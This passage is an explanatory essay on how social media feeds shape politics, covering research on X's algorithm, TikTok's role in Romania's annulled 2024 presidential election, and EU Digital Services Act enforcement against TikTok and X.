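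In *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), Pablo Barberá and co-authors studied whether politicians respond to online attention. They collected tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of the US Congress, news media, party supporters, people who follow politics closely and ordinary users. A program sorted the tweets into topics and recorded how much of each group's attention went to each topic every day. The researchers then tested which group's attention shifted first. The public counts as leading on gun control, for example, if a rise in its tweets about the topic on Monday helps predict a rise in legislators' tweets about it on Tuesday, beyond what the legislators' own earlier tweets would predict.

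Legislators followed the public more often than they led it, even after the researchers accounted for the media's influence. They responded more to their own party's supporters than to the general public. So if the feed mainly shifts the priorities of people on one side, as it seems to have done in 2023, that side's politicians are the most likely to notice.

Legislators who tweet about an issue after the public does are not necessarily reacting to the public. Both may be responding to the same event, and legislators may take longer because they consult their staff first. Barberá and co-authors show that legislators pay attention to what people discuss online. However, the tweets they studied date from before Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, so the study does not show what happens when an algorithm has influenced the discussion.

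Newer work suggests one way it could. Nikolas Schöll, Aina Gallego and Gaël Le Mens (2024) examined 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament. They found that women in parliament received more likes and reposts when they wrote about gender issues, and that this encouraged them to write about gender more. The algorithm affects what politicians learn from likes, because users can only like posts they see. If the feed shows a legislator's post about immigration to ten times as many people as her post about housing, the immigration post may get ten times as many likes. She may then conclude that her voters care more about immigration, even if they don't.

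Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues (2022) compared the issues covered by Swiss newspapers with those that parties and politicians raised on social media. The newspapers, parties and politicians all influenced one another, and overall none led the others more than it followed them. Nobody seems to have traced a change in how a feed ranks posts to a change in what a legislature debates, so an effect on the legislature's agenda is plausible but unproven.

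### Why an experiment found what the code did not show

The 2023 code had been public for three months when the experiment began, and thousands of people had read it. The scoring formula does not mention immigration, newspapers or conservatives. The political tilt came from what people were posting that summer and from the probabilities, which a model had learned from millions of users' behaviour. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a German media research institute's comment on the 2026 release, argues that any bias is now in the trained model and no longer in code that people can read.

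Publishing the model as well would have let someone with the users' data calculate which posts the algorithm promotes, as Huszár and colleagues did from inside Twitter. But that person still couldn't have calculated how those posts would affect people over seven weeks, or which accounts people would start to follow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point days after the first release, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but not how many more people saw them, because that depends on how users react and how the algorithm responds to those reactions. He concluded that understanding this loop takes extensive research and experiments.

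No single user could have discovered the effect. Someone who worries more about crime in September than in July can't tell whether her feed, the news or a burglary next door changed her mind. The researchers could detect the effect only because similar users had been randomly assigned different feeds.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the algorithm to change. The code is more useful for finding changes to test, such as a lower weight for replies. X could easily try that on a random group of users. Outsiders can run some of these tests with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used, but only on posts that X has already selected.

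Such findings also arrive late. The experiment ended in September 2023, but Nature didn't publish the results until February 2026, a month after X had published its new Grok-based system. Repeating the experiment would not be very expensive, since each participant could earn at most $10. However, researchers can do it without X's help only while X lets users switch to a chronological feed. X could withdraw that option in most countries, though European law requires it to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

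## Romania's annulled election and the inspection of feeds

The researchers who studied X could measure its feed's influence by comparing users randomly assigned to see it with users who were not. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had no such comparison and only days to judge how TikTok's feed had influenced a presidential election. It annulled the election. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, then opened an investigation of TikTok that was still open almost two years later.

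### How the Court came to annul the vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had averaged about 5 per cent in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute. On 24 November 2024 he came first with about 23 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right liberal, came second, and the two were due to meet in a runoff on 8 December.

Two other candidates asked the Court to annul the result, alleging that rivals had broken the rules on campaign money and deceived voters. The Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence services' notes on the campaign. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff, the Court annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

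The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) summarises the Court's reasons. The notes had revealed manipulation of voters and unequal opportunities for the candidates, through the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI and through campaign money from undeclared sources. (The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law.)

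Pieńkowski's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania’s Presidential Election* (2024) points out that the Court did not bar Georgescu from standing again. But the central election bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March 2025, and his supporters' protests turned into clashes, according to European Pravda's *ЕС отметил сотрудничество TikTok в расследовании относительно выборов в Румынии 2024 года* (2026). In May 2025 Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun against the nationalist George Simion.

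### Who promoted Georgescu

Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who had come third, welcomed the annulment. He said Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the results, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. His statement combines several claims. Coordinated accounts could have promoted Georgescu without TikTok's algorithm spreading their posts very far, and a video that reached millions could still have changed few votes. Whether Russia was behind any of this is a separate question.

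The evidence for coordinated promotion is the strongest. Romania's domestic intelligence service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, draws on the intelligence notes and journalists' reporting to describe how the promotion seems to have worked, but calls this evidence preliminary. A network of accounts produced fake engagement. Influencers in an undisclosed campaign described an ideal candidate without naming him. Supporters also funded political content through the gifts that viewers can send during livestreams.

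TikTok's figures partly support the claim. The company reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024 and more than 5,500 pieces of election content, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. It also found 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments in favour of Georgescu and of AUR, Simion's party. But Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this network to December 2024, after the first round on 24 November. The network is therefore good evidence that somebody bought support for Georgescu on a large scale, but weaker evidence of what voters had seen by the first round.

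None of this identifies who paid. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax inspectors had traced money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. An intelligence service may have evidence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't assess it.

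### Did TikTok's algorithm favour him?

TikTok might have deliberately given Georgescu an advantage, or its algorithm might have treated fake reactions as real. The declassified notes accused the company of favouring him by failing to label his videos as political. TikTok denied treating his account differently from any other candidate's, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company deliberately helped him.

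More plausibly, fake reactions misled the algorithm. Feeds rank posts largely by the reactions they are likely to get, so bought comments can get a video shown to real viewers, whose reactions then spread it further. *The Great Data Standoff* reports that the promotion also triggered TikTok's search recommendations, which led people to more videos about Georgescu. But his videos might have spread widely anyway, because many people liked them.

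TikTok could estimate how much the fake accounts contributed by removing their activity from its logs and calculating how the algorithm would have ranked each video without it. If a video with 2 million views would have had 1.4 million without the fake activity, the fake accounts added 600,000 views. The estimate would be rough, because some of the genuine reactions came from people who saw the video only because of the fake ones. TikTok does not appear to have published such an estimate.

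Outsiders have to use test accounts and record what the feed shows them. The campaign group Global Witness did this around the 2025 rerun and reported that TikTok showed its new accounts much more far-right content than other political content. The test doesn't show what happened in November 2024, and the imbalance could have arisen because far-right users posted more. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier test-account studies and found that their results often held only for a short time, because the platform and its videos keep changing.

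### Did the campaign change votes?

The main evidence that the campaign won votes is that Georgescu polled at 5 per cent and then received 23 per cent at the election. Other factors may explain at least part of this gap. The polls may have missed some of his supporters, and many people may have decided late. In October 2024 the Court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, whose backers then supported Georgescu, according to Pieńkowski.

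Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu. If the supporters he gained through TikTok would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign explains his place in the runoff only if it won him about one in six of his votes. That is a large share for a few weeks of videos, though not impossible for a candidate whom few people had heard of.

But Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes. If the campaign drew slightly more voters away from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who qualified for the runoff against Georgescu. So the campaign quite possibly affected the outcome, even if Georgescu would have come first without it.

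Nobody seems to have produced a reliable estimate of how many votes the videos changed. To make one, researchers would need to know who saw the videos and how those people would have voted without them. Even the findings of the X experiment can't be converted into a number of votes.

### Two days to decide

The Court annulled the election two days after the notes became public. It had summaries of the intelligence services' findings but no access to TikTok's logs or ranking system, and it held no hearing at which Georgescu could contest the notes.

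The best case for the annulment doesn't depend on TikTok's algorithm. Romanian law requires election advertising to carry identifying marks, and candidates must declare their spending. Georgescu had declared none, although people had evidently spent money on promoting him. A court can establish this from bank records and the videos themselves. Under the Council of Europe's code of good practice, an appeal body must also be able to annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome", which doesn't require proof that they did. Waiting was risky too, because voters might have elected a president within two days, and removing a president would have been much harder for a court than stopping the vote.

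The critics included Georgescu's opponents. OSW reports that Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff although nobody had accused her of anything, called the decision "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it extreme and deeply concerning, and noted that the same Court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier.

The Venice Commission set out what a court needs before it annuls an election, but did not judge the facts of the Romanian case. Annulment is a last resort because it overrules the voters. The decision should state the exact violations and the evidence for them, and it should not rest solely on classified intelligence, because nobody could then check it. The Romanian notes had been declassified before the Court used them, which partly meets this objection. But readers could see only the services' conclusions, not the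 data behind them.

The Venice Commission also thought that people must be able to challenge such a decision. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* reports that the commission would ideally have the highest election authority decide first and a constitutional court rule only on appeal. In Romania the Constitutional Court made the initial decision. APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*, a comment by a Romanian human rights group, objects that the court's ruling was final and that other courts refused to hear challenges to it. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) rejected Georgescu's application in February 2025. It has applied the right to free elections to parliamentary elections but not to presidential ones.

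The Court's ruling would have been better supported if it had relied mainly on the undeclared money and unlabelled advertising. The Court also held that Georgescu had benefited from aggressive promotion by platforms' algorithms. This may be true, but the Court could not test it, and two years later no public body has confirmed it.

### What the Digital Services Act opens to inspection

When Romania voted, the EU already had a law for examining feeds, the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. If content about another little-known candidate suddenly spread across such a platform, different people could investigate it in different ways.

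1. A user can read the main parameters of the feed. The platform must state in its terms which criteria matter most for what it recommends, and why. She might learn that the time people spend watching a video counts heavily, but not why this candidate's video reached her.
2. She can switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling her. On TikTok this feed shows popular videos, so a candidate whom fake accounts have made popular may still appear in it.
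3. The platform must assess its own systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include harm to elections, for example through fake accounts. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce them, such as changing its ranking.
4. An outside auditor, whom the platform pays, checks every year whether it has met its duties. The platform later publishes the audit and the risk assessment, without confidential parts.
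5. The Commission can demand internal data, require the company to explain how its algorithms work, and inspect its premises. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.
6. Researchers can study systemic risks with two kinds of data. They apply to the platform for data that anyone can see on it, such as public posts. For internal data they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then makes the request on their behalf.

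The last two powers matter most in the Romanian case. Only the Commission and vetted researchers can demand TikTok's logs, which could show how many views the fake accounts generated. The logs wouldn't show how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret. But researchers could survey people who agreed to share their viewing records, or check whether Georgescu did better in places where more people had seen the videos.

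The public reports are harder to use. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, their publication, built a searchable library of the reports that people can query through an AI assistant.

### The investigation of TikTok

The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve election data on 5 December 2024, the day before the Romanian ruling. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, press release, 2024).

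The investigation covers TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and its recommender system, in particular whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit it. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission is also checking whether TikTok took enough account of Romania's language and regional circumstances. The evidence in the investigation includes the declassified notes, TikTok's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, and internal documents.

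In January 2026 the Commission said it was still collecting facts, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its pace "unacceptably slow". The next month a spokesman described TikTok as extremely cooperative. In October the investigation was still open, and the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said every other election in Europe now contributed to it. More elections may provide more evidence about TikTok's general conduct, but they also give the Commission a reason to postpone an answer about Romania. Meanwhile TikTok has taken steps to detect and label political accounts better.

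A separate investigation of TikTok, which began in February 2024, has got further. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found TikTok's public archive of advertisements inadequate. Regnier said this was "not helping" the election inquiry, according to Finance News Network's *TikTok charged with breaching EU digital rules over ad transparency*. TikTok settled the matter that December with binding commitments. But even a complete archive of declared advertisements would omit posts by influencers who hide that they were paid.

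In the same investigation, the Commission has also examined the feed itself, and on 6 November 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok repeatedly shows vulnerable users videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm still gives priority to subjects they watched before, according to *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*. This suggests that regulators can reach specific conclusions about how a ranking system behaves. TikTok can still contest the finding, and the Commission has not yet fined it under the DSA.

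### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whether it had verified an account, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing an account for verified status.

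The decision does not find that X's feed harmed elections or public debate. The Commission is examining the feed in a separate investigation, which it widened in January 2026 to include the new Grok-based ranking system, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. It nevertheless offered changes, which the Commission accepted on 15 July after rejecting an earlier set. X promised to process eligible researchers' applications faster, let them collect public data automatically and give them free access to its data interface. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) welcomes the promises but worries that X made them only to avoid daily penalties. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department applied to support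 X's court case, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision.

### Researchers ask for data

The Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests for public data (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that wanted to study risks to Hungary's 2026 election, sued X after being refused access. It had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it access to public data, without limits on quantity, until the end of June. The ruling also confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they work instead of in Ireland, where X has its EU base.

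Requests for internal data have produced less. The procedure opened in October 2025, almost a year after the Romanian vote. A researcher applies through an online portal, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based checks her independence, data security and need for the data. If she passes, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes, and it and the regulator may go to mediation before she receives any data.

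One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 and rejected the application on five of seven points. For example, the team had not proved its research status or shown well enough that it could keep the data secure. Some strictness is reasonable, since TikTok's logs record what millions of people watch. But the first answer took 80 working days, which is longer than most election campaigns.

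By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). A Commission official told Brandstätter that the process was improving as guidance developed. There appears to be no public report since then of a researcher receiving internal data, so nobody has yet used this route to study what happened in Romania.

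### Does supervising feeds let governments control speech?

X and its supporters call the fine censorship. US Vice President JD Vance has made the same criticism of DSA enforcement in general, according to The Christian Post's *X challenges $140M fine under Europe's free speech censorship law*. X also says the Commission's investigation was superficial and violated the company's right to defend itself.

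The charge of censorship does not fit the fine well, because none of the three breaches concerns an opinion posted on X. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the researchers wanted data that anyone could already buy from X for $5,000 a month or more.

The objection is stronger against the rules on systemic risk. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and a company that could lose 6 per cent of its turnover may show fewer lawful political posts without any official asking it to. Officials also have political preferences. Regnier told Romanian journalists that the Commission would of course prefer a European party to win. He insisted that it did not mind who won and wanted only to make sure that the result reflected the citizens' choice, but this might not reassure a supporter of Georgescu.

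Regnier also replied that no technology executive should interfere in an election because of his own preferences. This is a good point, because leaving feeds unsupervised gives their owners the power that critics fear governments will have. But his argument justifies some kinds of supervision better than others. A rule that platforms must remove fake accounts and label paid posts applies equally to every candidate, whereas an order to show people less about immigration would favour one side, even if officials described it as reducing a risk.

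The public needs to see the Commission's reasoning to tell which kind of supervision it is carrying out. Fabbri notes that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. The Commission had not published its decision to fine X for a lack of transparency when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in Washington released a partly redacted copy on X in January 2026. Marsh and Seiling say the Commission must publish a version in any case, once it has taken account of the rights of those named in it. Until then, the public had to rely on the copy released by the Commission's opponents to learn the reasons for the fine.
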